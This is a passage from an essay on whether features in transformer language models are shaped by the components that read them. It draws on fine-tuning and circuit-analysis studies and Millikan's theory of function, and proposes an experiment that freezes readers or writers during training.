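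There was a similar conflict between the two readers in the earlier example, whose gradients nearly cancelled at the producer. Monea and colleagues' result suggests that training produces such compromises in real transformers, and that a writer shared between two sets of readers is adapted to each less well than it could be. They also measured the gradients directly and found that, at every distance up to 512 tokens, the ordinary positions in the separated model received relatively more gradient from future losses than positions in a standard transformer did, and the extra positions received less.

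That 0.02 is a small difference, though, and cooperation in Artiga's sense doesn't require that either side be served perfectly.

### What fine-tuning changes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a narrower set of texts or tasks. This could change the components that write a feature, those that read it, or both, and the few available studies support different answers.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small for three epochs on completing a range of years with a later year than the first. The components responsible were mostly the same as before, but they did the job better. The score measured how much probability went to correct years rather than incorrect ones. After fine-tuning, these components alone scored 84 per cent, as much as the whole model had before, and the whole model scored 95 per cent. Head 9.1, one of the important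 readers, still attended to much the same tokens and still influenced the logits and the layer 9 MLP. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the existing arrangement between writers and readers.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed models through fine-tuning on five mathematical tasks and found more reorganisation. New circuits emerged, and the connections between components changed more than the set of components did. A connection depends on both its producer and its consumer, so these changes don't show which of the two changed. Suppose a connection's strength is the product of a producer weight and a consumer weight, both initially 1, and fine-tuning raises the target strength from 1 to 2. The connection doubles in strength whether both weights are free to change and rise to about 1.41, or the producer is frozen and the consumer's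 weight rises to 2.

Swapping parts between the two versions of the model would distinguish these cases. Pairing the old producer with the new consumer gives 1.41 if both have changed and 2 if only the consumer has changed. In a real model, a researcher could take the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a single head and feed each one the feature as the pretrained model writes it, then as the fine-tuned model writes it.

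This difference matters for what the feature represents. If fine-tuning only strengthens a reader's response, we have no reason to think the feature represents anything new. If new readers start using a feature whose writers stay frozen, they are like a probe that an engineer connects to a finished model. The feature keeps the content it acquired in pretraining, and the new readers use it. If the writers change as well, the new readers start to become part of the history that shaped the feature.

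That share may be small at first. Suppose fine-tuning a model to label statements as true or false moves the weight that writes its truth direction from 1 to 1.02. The readers that produce the labels accounted for 0.1 per cent of the weight before fine-tuning and account for about 2 per cent afterwards. Someone who counts all of a feature's history equally would say that the feature still represents what it did after pretraining.

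But Millikan's functions explain why a thing *continues* to exist, so recent history has some priority. With weight decay, an unused weight shrinks, as the producer's did in the earlier example. After enough fine-tuning only on labels, the weight would have its current size because of the readers that produce the labels, however it first arose. The content would then have changed gradually, not at any one step.

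Real networks keep traces of their early training for a long time. Yosinski and colleagues built a network with layers already trained on one half of ImageNet, then trained all of it on the other half for another 450,000 iterations. It was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a network trained only on the second half, so the old features' contribution had lasted through the retraining.

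### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to follow one feature and all its readers through training. According to Rofin and colleagues, other groups have tracked features, circuits and the specialisation of heads across saved versions of a model. Rofin and colleagues' method divides credit for a feature among three sources of gradient, but it groups all readers at later positions into one source. Singh and colleagues controlled what individual parts of a circuit received, but didn't measure how much each reader contributed to the writers' weights.

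The missing experiment would start with an ordinary training run. A researcher would record each reader's share of the gradient at the feature's writers and, at regular intervals, change the feature in one reader's input at a time to see when each reader began to respond and to what. They would then repeat the run from the same starting weights, once with one reader frozen and once with the writers frozen.

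If a reader and the writers had adapted to each other, freezing the reader should change the writers, for example by changing which texts activate the feature. Freezing the writers should also change what the reader does with the feature. If only the second change occurred, the adaptation would be one-sided and the reader would fail Millikan's condition. Other readers might take over from a frozen one, as the induction heads did, so the researcher would have to freeze groups of readers too. Repeating the experiments with several sets of starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

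Freezing each possible reader of a layer 5 feature in GPT-2 small, one at a time, would take 79 extra training runs, and freezing groups of readers would take more. The same experiment on the induction circuit in Singh and colleagues' model would take little compute, since a standard training run took them about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.
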